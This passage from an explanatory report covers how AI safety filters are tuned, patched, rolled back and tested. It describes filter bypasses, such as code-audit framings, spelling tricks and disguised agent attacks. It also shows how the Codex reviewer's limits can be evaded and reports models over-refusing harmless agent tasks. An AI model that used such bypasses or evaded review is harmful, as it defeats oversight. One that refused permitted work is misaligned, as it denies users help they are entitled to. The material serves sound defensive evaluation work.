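A cascade can also miss attacks because its second stage checks only what the first stage escalates. Suppose the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those. The system then catches 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of attacks and misses 6.9%. Most of the missed attacks (5 of the 6.9 percentage points) never reached the second stage.

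| Attacks the first stage escalates | Share of those the second stage catches | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 6.9% |
| 95% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 98% | 11.8% |

Even a perfect second stage would let 5% of attacks through, so improving the first stage helps more here. The last row shows what could happen if an operator escalated less traffic to save money. Users would see no new blocks and might see slightly fewer, but the share of attacks that pass would rise by 70%. An engineering team could easily treat such a change as routine cost-cutting and skip the safety review.

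The 95% also depends on the attacks used to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their two-stage cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal testing, but a new kind of attack might trigger the first stage less often. Operators can find out which stage misses an attack by running every test attack through both stages, including those the first stage would not have escalated.

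OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports figures for a two-stage cybersecurity cascade. OpenAI set the first stage to recognise at least 90% of cyber-related content. On a deliberately hard set of answers, the second stage caught 88.8% of those it should have blocked, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged should have been blocked. Multiplying the two catch rates gives about 80%, so the cascade would miss about 20% of what it should block. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the second stage was tested on hard cases, and could be too low for an attacker who hides the topic from the first stage. Testers found six universal bypasses of the second stage in 1,375 hours. OpenAI released the model anyway, relying partly on its other safeguards, and said it would fix the bypasses.

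### Verifying the person

Some of those false alarms would be hard to remove with any amount of training. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". A defender who wants to fix the code and an attacker who has copied it can send the same words. OpenAI therefore launched a programme in February 2026 that loosens the filter for people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

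By April OpenAI was adding tiers with stricter checks and fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which at the time gave only about 40 organisations access to an early version of Mythos.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differ. An ordinary user who asked for a working exploit for a published software flaw got a warning or a refusal. A verified user got the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. The verified user's model declined to run the exploit against a live website and offered defensive help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group of users, ran it.

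OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier to most defenders for work such as code review and malware analysis. The Red tier gives access to specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the default GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together, compared with 2% for the Blue version and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

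According to Axios, Blue users get GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber filter. If so, removing the filter let through only another half a percentage point of these requests, and the model's own training accounts for nearly all the remaining refusals. An operator who loosens a filter for verified users may find that the model's training, not the filter, was blocking their requests. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, its main purpose.

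Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, now longer because of demand |
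| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, they also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of competence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Every tier still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests wrongly blocked.

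### Where the risk goes

If the operator leaves the default filter unchanged, an anonymous attacker gains nothing from verified access. The danger is that an attacker obtains a verified account. Suppose security specialists account for 30,000 of the 50,000 monthly wrong blocks in the earlier example, and the operator verifies them all and lifts the filter for them. Wrong blocks fall to 20,000. Now suppose one of the approved accounts belongs to an attacker who used to send 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests, 49 of which the filter stopped. If all 50 now get through, misses rise from 20 to 69, which is worse than the 60 after raising the threshold for everyone.

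Tests of the default filter would not detect this, because its error rates on everyone else's traffic stay the same. But the operator knows whose account it is, and can investigate and close it. For this reason, Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data for misuse monitoring. Some organisations are exempt from this requirement, so Anthropic has less data to investigate if one of their accounts is misused.

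OpenAI acknowledges that a bad actor might pass its vetting, the company that verifies identities might make a mistake, or a banned user might return under another name. An attacker could also steal an account from someone who passed honestly, so the filter also depends on login security. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to have phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, which a fake website can't capture. Anthropic will require the same for Defense Access from 15 December. Until then, Defense Access users can use API keys, the passwords that programs use, only if the keys expire within seven days. An attacker who steals a key could still send many requests in that time.

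Access can also spread from an approved firm to its clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a security firm sells, and clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients do either.

Verified access will still exclude many people with legitimate needs. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and people on Anthropic's free plan can't join at all. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These rules may be sensible, but under them two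 people doing the same harmless work can face different filters because of where they live or whom they work for.

The default filter could also get less attention once specialists move to a looser tier. They send many of the requests it wrongly blocks and are best able to explain why a block was wrong. After they move, complaints and total blocks fall, even if a student asking the same questions gets blocked as often as before. An operator needs to measure wrong blocks separately for unverified users to see whether they are better off.

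## Tightening after an incident, and undoing a bad patch

An operator can spend weeks retraining a classifier or verifying specialists to fix a false positive, because the harm from a wrong block rarely grows over time. A published bypass does more damage as more people learn of it and try it, so operators often write tightening patches within days or hours. Patches written this fast can fit the reported attack so closely that variants of it still work, or block so much harmless traffic that the operator has to withdraw them.

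### From containment to a permanent patch

Once the operator has reproduced the attack, it first limits the damage while somebody works on the patch. Suspending the accounts that use the technique takes minutes and affects few other people, but attackers can open new accounts. Blocking the exact prompt is just as quick but stops only those who copy it. Sending all requests on a subject to the fallback model stops far more attacks but also disrupts a lot of harmless work. The most drastic step is to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026 under the export controls.

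These measures need an end date. If nobody removes a crude emergency block, it becomes part of the filter, and the person reviewing complaints six months later may not know why it's there.

The operator then writes the patch and tests it on the reported attack, variants of that attack, and harmless requests that resemble it. Someone other than the patch's author should write the variants, since the author will tend to think of ones the patch already covers. Within hours of release, appeals and the block rate will show whether the patch is too broad. Testers need to keep attacking the patched filter to find out whether it's too narrow.

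### Why a patch can score 99% and still fail

Suppose attackers get forbidden answers by presenting their requests as part of a code audit. The operator has one reported conversation, uses a language model to write 1,000 rewordings of it, trains the classifier on 800 and tests it on the other 200. The classifier is almost guaranteed to score 99%, because all 1,000 share the audit framing and it only has to recognise that. An attacker can remove the one feature it relies on by presenting the same request as a homework exercise. For this reason, the 99% that Anthropic reported for its June classifier on the Amazon technique is hard to interpret.

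The operator could instead block everything that looks like a code audit, though the homework version of the attack would still get through. If 200,000 of the 10,000,000 harmless requests in the earlier example are audits, wrong blocks would rise from 50,000 a month to about 249,000. Nearly all the new ones would affect programmers, whose justified complaints would again put pressure on the operator to loosen the filter.

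A patch that wrongly blocked only 2% of harmless audits would add at most 4,000 wrong blocks. To get a rate that low, the operator has to train the classifier on harmless audits as well as harmful ones, so that it can't rely on the audit framing to predict the label. The training data also has to include harmful requests in other framings, or the same request will get through when it is framed as homework.

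### Turning a few attacks into training data

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a filter could adapt after its operator had seen only a few attacks. They assumed that no filter will stop every attack, so the operator should watch for new ones and patch quickly. In their method, a language model writes many variations of an observed attack, aimed at other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using these variations, and the best was to retrain a classifier on the observed attacks, the generated ones and ordinary queries.

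After one example of each attack strategy, this cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions. If an attack had worked 60% of the time before the patch, those factors would leave success rates of 0.25% and 4%. Both are large improvements, but an attacker who altered the technique would succeed 16 times as often as one who repeated it. An operator who tested only repeats would report the lower rate without knowing that altered attacks succeed more often.

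Peng and colleagues also counted refusals on ordinary chatbot conversations, because a classifier could stop every attack by blocking everything. But they used a fixed set of altered attacks, and nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier, so a determined attacker might succeed much more often than 4% of the time.

Later systems try to automate the first step, noticing that something new has got through. One, AdaptiveGuard, flags prompts that look unlike its training data and retrains on them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six new threats. It flagged 20–60% of the material on four of them. It flagged nothing on the other two, which were kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so it had no examples of them to retrain on.

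### Sangfor's self-evolving filter

Ming and colleagues at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, built an automated loop for updating the safety filter the company sells to businesses. The filter is a small language model that labels each conversation harmful or harmless. Updating it by hand for one new threat used to take 40 to 90 hours, and the team managed three or four threats a month. The automated loop takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

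A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that the filter has a gap. They hear of new attack techniques from customers, internal testers, research papers and forums. To find harmful subjects that nobody has reported, the system looks for traffic far in meaning from anything in the training data. Once a group of such conversations reaches 30, the system passes it to staff. The staff then write a description of the threat and attach at least 30 examples.

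Next, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new style of attack, such as writing requests in classical Chinese, the models infer rewriting rules from examples of the attack and apply them to old requests, both harmful and harmless, so the training data includes plenty of harmless classical Chinese. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, every harmless example is also on that subject, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. This is the first guard against over-blocking, because the classifier can't predict the label from the style or subject alone.

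The second guard depends on the current filter's mistakes. The system runs the current filter eight times on each new example and calls the example hard if the filter ever gets it wrong or averages 80% confidence or less. It keeps all the hard examples, but most of them fall in one class, harmful or harmless. In the gambling round, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones. The imbalance arose because the current filter let most harmful gambling requests through. Training on the hard examples alone would push the new filter towards blocking, so the system adds easy examples to both classes. It adds half as many easy examples as hard ones to the class the current filter handled better, and a quarter as many to the other. Here that means about 280 easy harmless examples and 380 easy harmful ones.

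Ming and colleagues compared this mix with several others. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful requests blocked, and "wrong" is the share of harmless requests blocked.

| Training examples | Gambling: caught | Gambling: wrong | Role-play: caught | Role-play: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |
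| Hard examples only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard examples, plus easy ones at the higher rate on the worse-handled side | 96.6% | 8.0% | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| Hard examples, plus easy ones at the higher rate on the better-handled side (Sangfor's choice) | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Using all 4,000 examples worked about as well as Sangfor's mix, so the selection's main benefit is a smaller training set. The harmless examples do most to prevent over-blocking. A patch written after an incident can also make a filter less restrictive. In the role-play columns, the original filter blocked two-thirds of harmless requests, while the patched one blocked fewer than one in fifty and caught as many harmful requests. These rates apply to requests that resemble the threat, and the paper gives no wrong-block rate for customers' ordinary traffic.

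The system judges each new version by its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of blocks that are correct. It releases a version that scores at least 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score is below 90, the system generates new data. If it is between 90 and 95, the system runs a round of reinforcement learning that penalises misses more than wrong blocks. People take over after two failures.

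This rule has no separate limit on wrong blocks. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, a filter that caught 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless ones would score 95.2 and pass. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so a filter could lose a few points in every round without failing. That gradual decline didn't happen over the six published rounds, from v0 to v6. The score on classical Chinese was 96.7 when the filter first learned it and 96.2 five versions later.

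Scores were less steady on attacks the filter hadn't yet been trained on. The reinforcement learning in the role-play round raised the score on every threat already covered in training, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised as mathematical symbols, which became the next round's threat. An operator who tests a patch only on known attacks can't detect this kind of loss.

From April to June 2026 the loop closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models generated poor training data. Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on published attacks they hadn't used in training. On mathematical disguises it scored 92.4, compared with 97.0 on Sangfor's own traffic, so the patch carried over to variants, but less well. They don't report any attacks on the final version that were designed to get around its defences.

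Two features of the loop make a bad patch easier to deal with. Each version starts from the same base model and trains on all the data kept so far, so Sangfor can discard a bad round without any of it carrying over into the next version. Staff must also confirm every threat before a round begins, a step Ming and colleagues keep to stop attackers from feeding the loop false evidence.

### The Codex review prompt

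OpenAI changed and then restored a filter that runs on written instructions, without any retraining. Its programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in April, in which a second AI agent gives that approval instead of the user. The second agent follows a written policy. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, this policy is a text file in Codex's public code that companies and individual users can adapt.

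OpenAI released the stable version of Codex CLI 0.144.0 on 9 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), and released version 0.144.2 on 13 July. The release note for 0.144.2, reproduced in the blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, states that the update restored the previous review policy, request format and tool behaviour after "rolling back a prompting regression". So a change to the reviewer's prompt had gone wrong, and OpenAI undid it within days. The note doesn't specify which kind of error had increased.

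According to the blog post, the new prompt mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. This is plausible, but the post cites the release notes for 0.144.0, and OpenAI is unlikely to have listed the fault there on the day it shipped. Most of the user complaints in the post are about a separate classifier that detects hacking, and several date from before July. There is therefore good evidence that the rollback undid a bad patch, but only weak evidence that the problem was over-blocking.

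If the reviewer did start rejecting routine actions, Codex's own rules would have made the disruption worse, because Codex stops a task after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The reviewer normally rejects about 1% of actions, so this seldom happens. If a patch raised the rate to 20%, an average run of 50 reviews would include ten rejections, and long tasks would keep stopping. Users can override a rejection, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too. This gives them some relief from a bad patch without loosening the filter for everyone.

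Over-blocking can also make an agent less safe, because users can switch the filter off. Trębacz and colleagues found that frequent approval requests led people to switch to a mode with no sandbox or review. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. In tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If a stricter prompt raised this to 95% but annoyed users so much that 5% of such cases moved to sessions without review, the overall rate would fall slightly to 90.25%, while tests of the reviewer would still show an improvement.

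The rollback also restored the old policy's misses, including whatever the new prompt was meant to catch. If that policy was still close to the one OpenAI tested in April, it let through about one in ten of the synthetic overstepping cases. According to the note, OpenAI had to restore the request format and tool behaviour along with the policy text, so an operator who has saved only the old prompt may not be able to get the old filter back.

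### Two antivirus updates that broke computers

Antivirus companies have long sent out new detection rules every day, often in response to attacks in progress. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an update with a rule for a virus called Wecorl. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the rule also matched svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run. The antivirus software removed or isolated the file, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

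McAfee withdrew the update within hours and estimated that it had affected less than half a percent of its business customers, but at the University of Michigan's medical school, about 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed. Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't installed it, but technicians had to repair many of the others by hand, because a computer without a network connection couldn't download the fix.

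The company traced the failure to a recent change in its testing, which had left out the affected combination of Windows and antivirus versions. It promised extra checks on any rule that touched critical system files, and a central list of those files for its software to consult before removing anything. That list is a safer kind of exception because it names specific files that the company has checked.

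CrowdStrike's failure was much larger. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out rules to detect a newly observed technique that attackers were using to control computers they had broken into. One rule checked a 21st input, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The software tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules of the same type had worked since March because none checked the 21st input. A fault in the program that validated new rules let this one through.

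CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to delete the faulty file on each one. The incident shows how much damage an untested emergency update can do, though it wasn't a false positive, because the rules hadn't mistaken anything harmless for an attack.

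Before the crash, customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but detection rules went to everyone at once. The company treated rules as data, which seemed less risky than code. Afterwards, it began releasing rules in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and let customers control when they received them. It also added tests and made the software check how many inputs it had. An AI company could make the same mistake by letting staff edit a review prompt without the tests it requires for a new classifier.

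### Deciding whether to roll back

Most AI filters run on the operator's own servers, so the operator can restore an old version for all users in minutes, and a wrongly blocked user can try again. (Codex is a partial exception, because its default review policy comes with the program, and users may have to install a new release to get the old policy back.) This makes rollback easy, and tempting when many users are complaining. But more people may now know the bypass than when the old filter was last in use.

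Suppose, using invented figures, that the example filter missed 20 harmful requests per month before the incident and would miss 200 per month now that the audit technique is public. The operator rushed out a broad patch and has since written a narrower one.

| Choice | Wrong blocks a month | Misses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the broad patch | 150,000 | 40 |
| Replace it with the narrow patch | 54,000 | 90 |
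| Restore the old filter | 50,000 | 200 |

Replacing the broad patch with the narrow one removes 1,920 wrong blocks for each extra miss. Then restoring the old filter removes only 36 more for each extra miss. An operator who compares only the broad patch and the old filter will find about 625 wrong blocks removed per extra miss, and may roll back without noticing that the narrow patch would remove nearly all of the same wrong blocks with less than a third of the extra misses.

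Whether avoiding 1,920 wrong blocks justifies one more miss depends on how much harm the miss could do. For a filter on ordinary hacking questions, where weaker models give similar answers, it probably does. For a filter that guards against biological weapons, the operator might reasonably keep the broad patch until it has something better. If the patch has broken the filter in a way the operator doesn't understand, the patched filter's miss rate is also unknown, and the old version is usually safer because its weaknesses are known. After any rollback, the operator should rerun the original attack and keep the containment measures in place until a new patch is ready.

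### Staged release during an attack

Releasing a patch in stages limits the harm if the patch is bad, but leaves some users on the vulnerable version for longer. Suppose the operator applies the broad patch to 1% of accounts for one hour, 10% for the next four hours and 50% for the next twelve, then to everyone. On average, this exposes the service as much as delaying the full release by 0.99 × 1 + 0.90 × 4 + 0.50 × 12 = 10.6 hours. The patch prevents 160 misses a month, or about one every four and a half hours, so staging would let through two or three more harmful requests than an immediate full release.

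The average is too optimistic if attackers have several accounts. They need only one account still on the old filter, so the patch may give almost no protection until the last stage, 17 hours in. That would mean about four more harmful requests. Attackers with an account in each group can also compare the two versions and learn what the patch detects.

It may be worth accepting four extra misses to avoid tens of thousands of wrong blocks. But if the bypass has just gone viral and those 160 requests arrive in one day, the same release schedule would let through about 71 of them on average, or 113 if attackers use unpatched accounts. The number missed depends on how fast the attack is spreading, which the operator can only estimate from the attempts it has detected.

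The operator can shorten the delay by first running the patched filter silently on all traffic, recording what it would block while the old filter still makes the decisions. The example service receives about 14,000 requests an hour, enough to show within an hour or so whether a patch would double the number of blocks. If it wouldn't, the operator can release the patch to everyone at once. CrowdStrike's faulty rules would have crashed a computer even in a silent trial, but a trial on a few of the company's own machines would have revealed the fault within minutes. For the most dangerous subjects, the operator can release the patch to everyone immediately and review a sample of its blocks during the first hour, because it can lift a wrong block later but can't take back an answer.

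## Testing a patch before release

Most patches can wait for a full release test, but during an attack an operator may have only hours to test one. The full test should be the same whether a patch loosens the filter or tightens it. Developers tend to measure the error they set out to fix, but either kind of patch can make the filter block some harmless requests it used to allow and allow some harmful ones it used to block. The test needs five sets of requests.

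| Test set | What it catches | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Every past bypass, with variants | Old attacks that work again | Developers train on it, and attackers move to other methods |
| Fresh adaptive attacks | Openings that only the new version has | The next change to the filter, because the attacks fit one version |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | Wrong blocks set off by alarming words or subjects | Later filters learn the examples and pass nearly all of them |
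| Ordinary traffic | Wrong blocks that nobody thought to look for | Users and products change |
| Matched pairs that differ only in harmfulness | A classifier that goes by topic or style | A change of scope makes one half of a pair the wrong label |

### Old attacks and new ones

The archive of past bypasses matters because retraining can undo an old fix. The paper *MADAR* (2025) describes how malware detectors get worse at recognising older malware when developers update them with only the latest samples. Attackers can then send the old files again, sometimes slightly altered. An operator should therefore keep bypasses that nobody has used for years, and hold some of them out of the training data. If the classifier has trained on every bypass in the archive, a perfect score may only show that it has memorised them.

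Tests need variants of each archived bypass as well as its original text. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a kind of regression in which the new version still classifies the original sample correctly but misclassifies a slightly altered one that the old version got right. Replaying only the original text would miss this regression.

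Results on a fixed list of attacks usually overstate how robust a filter is. In *Enmo Safety*, K. S. Khan and colleagues (2026) tested keyword rules and written instructions wrapped around several chat models. The rules flagged 38.7% of the attacks in a standard test set, but only 0.4% after any one of three simple changes to the attacks' spelling or characters. The paper also cites earlier work, SafeEvalAgent, in which measured safety kept falling as the test got harder.

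The same experiment provides some of the most direct evidence that fixing false positives can help attackers. To reduce needless refusals, the wrapper included an instruction to complete the task whenever no rule had fired. With that instruction, one model completed 16% of harmful agent tasks when the attacks were disguised, compared with none without the wrapper. A second model completed 28%, compared with 12% without it. When the researchers reworded the instruction so that it no longer implied the request was safe, the rates fell to 0% and 8%, but refusals of harmless agent tasks rose on all four models tested. Each model faced only 25 harmful tasks, so 16% is four tasks, and chance could explain either result alone. But in both models, harmful completions rose with the original instruction and fell after the rewording, which is the pattern to look for when testing a patch.

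Fresh attacks give a fair comparison only if testers spend the same time on both versions, with the same tools and the same knowledge of how each works. Some testers should start with the old version and others with the new one, because testers improve with practice.

Automated attackers need checking too, because the models may refuse to write attacks. Pal and colleagues gave their attackers several attempts and, in the hardest test, the exact list of requests that Uber's filter allows. The filter still blocked over 85% of the attacks. But the commercial models used as attackers refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, so the test was easier than it looks.

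For each harmful test, the operator should record separately whether the request got past the filter and whether the whole system gave a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues call the first measure the pass guardrail rate and the second the attack success rate. If the main model refuses a request that the filter let through, the gap in the filter shows up only in the pass guardrail rate. The gap still matters because a later model may not refuse the request.

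Testing also requires deciding which answers are harmful, and language models are unreliable judges of borderline cases. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two model judges agreed almost perfectly on which harmless requests a model had refused (a correlation of 0.990), but much less on whether borderline answers were harmful (0.356). Khan and colleagues found that their judge had counted a model as obeying a planted instruction when its summary only mentioned the instruction. After they corrected this and ran new tests, one model that had seemed vulnerable followed none of the planted instructions. Operators should use the same judge for both versions, hide which version produced each answer, and have people check the answers that differ.

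### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Tests on harmful requests alone can't distinguish a good filter from one that blocks everything. Adding ordinary harmless requests helps, but these are often too easy to classify. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that one filter's block rate was about 85 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for ordinary harmless ones. When the researchers used harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, the gap shrank to about 20 points.

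A model trained to be more cautious may refuse a routine programming question such as "How to kill a python process", an example from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). XSTest (2023), an early benchmark for this problem, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench followed with a much larger, machine-written collection. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, several models refuse far more of the safe prompts in XSTest than in OR-Bench, so an operator who used only one benchmark might reach the wrong conclusion about a patch.

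XSTest is now too small and too easy to provide much evidence about a filter, though developers still use it, as in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest, or 12 of 250 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 8%. The prompts have also been public for three years, so a filter's training data may well include them.

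Newer tests focus on particular fields and products. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two downloadable filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. A test with only harmful questions would not have shown this difference, which a hospital would notice.

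Agents also need their own tests. In Khan and colleagues' first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the safe XSTest prompts but 77.8% of a small set of harmless agent tasks. Many of those refusals were only statements that the model couldn't run the tools, which the researchers had described in text but not connected. An operator has to read a sample of such refusals before blaming a filter.

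Testing on ordinary traffic shows how often users will run into wrong blocks, provided the sample matches what they send. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested one filter on seven collections of everyday prompts. With one of the models, the filter wrongly blocked no coding or school-maths questions, but it wrongly blocked 5.3% of a set of general instructions. A test set of mostly maths questions would make it look as if the filter almost never does this.

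### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two requests with the same subject and style and of similar length, only one of which is harmful. One might ask how to recognise a forged invoice and the other how to forge one. The filter passes only if it allows the first and blocks the second.

Scoring by pair reveals when a classifier relies on the subject of a request. A filter that blocks both requests in half of the pairs and allows both in the rest catches 50% of the harmful requests and allows 50% of the harmless ones. Those rates make it look weak but functional, yet it gets no pairs right because it never treats the two requests in a pair differently. A filter that blocks everything also scores zero.

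Pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, can test both loosening and tightening patches. If a loosening patch makes the classifier treat protein purification as harmless, the harmful requests in the purification pairs will start to pass. A tightening patch that makes it treat code audits as dangerous will block the harmless requests in the audit pairs. However, experts have to write the pairs by hand, and in virology or hacking the two requests may differ only in who is asking. Reviewers should leave such pairs out of the score.

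### Why averages hide regressions

Two versions of a filter can have the same miss rate but miss different attacks. The table shows three hypothetical patches, each tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The unpatched version missed 20 of those requests.

| Patch | Misses after the patch | Newly missed | Newly caught | Paired test (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
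| C | 32 | 18 | 6 | 0.02 |

Patches A and B both leave the miss rate at 2%, but B lets in 15 attacks that the old version stopped and catches 15 others that the old version missed. If the attacks B lets in include a public universal bypass and the ones it newly catches are obscure, B has made the filter less safe.

A negative flip is a test case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. Some later papers divide by only the cases that the old version got right, which gives a higher figure, so rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

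Such flips are common even in updates that improve average performance. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes a Gemini update that judged search results more accurately overall but got wrong 5.7% of the cases that the previous model had judged correctly. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved.

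The last column of the table gives the result of McNemar's test, which counts only the requests that the two versions treated differently. If a patch makes no net difference, each of these flips is equally likely to go either way. For patch C, 24 requests flipped and 18 of them became misses. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A test that compared only the totals, 20 misses with 32, would give about 9%, and the operator might then dismiss the increase.

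But a high *p* doesn't mean that a patch is safe. Patch B's 15 flips each way are consistent with a true miss rate about 1.1 percentage points higher than before, a rise of more than half. With Khan and colleagues' wrapper, one model failed 10 tests it had passed without it and passed only four it had failed (*p* = 0.18). The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't justify releasing the wrapper. The operator should decide in advance how large a rise in misses is acceptable and release the patch only if the data rule out anything larger.

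Rejecting any patch that adds even one miss also works badly with small test sets. Khan and colleagues used this rule to reject a version that had raised the number of unsafe answers from two to three on one model. On 290 new tests, the rejected version did at least as well as the accepted one on both models. If a patch like B made no real difference and its 30 flips were random, the rule would reject it about 43% of the time.

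Someone should read every attack that the old filter caught and the patched one misses, whatever the totals are. The operator can then block a release because of one severe regression, or approve it despite several trivial ones.

### Training a classifier to keep its old catches

Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. *Positive-Congruent Training* penalises the new classifier for departing from the old one. In the form that Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, used, each training example adds a penalty of

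(*α* + *β* × *c*) × ½ × (new score − old score)²

where *c* is 1 if the old version classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. A further setting controls how much the total penalty counts against ordinary accuracy.

With plain updating, the main detector newly missed about 3% of malware after each update, and some simpler detectors newly missed more than 6%. The penalty cut these regressions by roughly half or more. On one collection of apps, newly missed malware fell from 3.17% to 1.05%, while the share of malware detected barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.7%. On a second collection, newly missed malware fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but detection also dropped, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

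So a classifier can have fewer regressions and still miss more malware. One likely reason is that the penalty also discouraged the new classifier from correcting old mistakes. The researchers set *α* to 1 and *β* to 0.5, so examples the old version got right had a weight of 1.5, and those it got wrong still had a weight of 1. An operator who adopts this method has to check total misses as well as flips.

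*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises two other approaches. One sets a hard limit on the negative flip rate, which can be zero, and trains the best model that stays within it. The other keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' outputs case by case. A filter could do this by blocking whatever either version blocks, so it would catch every attack the old version would have caught. This suits a patch meant to tighten the filter but not one meant to loosen it, because all of the old version's wrong blocks would remain.

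Predicting which requests will flip is harder. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, such as the new model's confidence and how far its output had moved from the old model's, and found that none worked best across all tasks and updates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that even cases the old model classified with high confidence can flip. An operator who retrains a classifier therefore needs to test more than the requests that the old model scored near the threshold. Testing only those requests is enough if nothing but the threshold changed.

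### How many tests are enough

If a filter catches all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate on attacks of that kind could still be about 1%. That rate may be tolerable for common hacking questions, but the test gives little evidence that a filter can stop nearly every request for help with a biological weapon.

Comparing two versions takes more tests. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed for each version is about

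7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation and can allow for the same items being difficult for both models.

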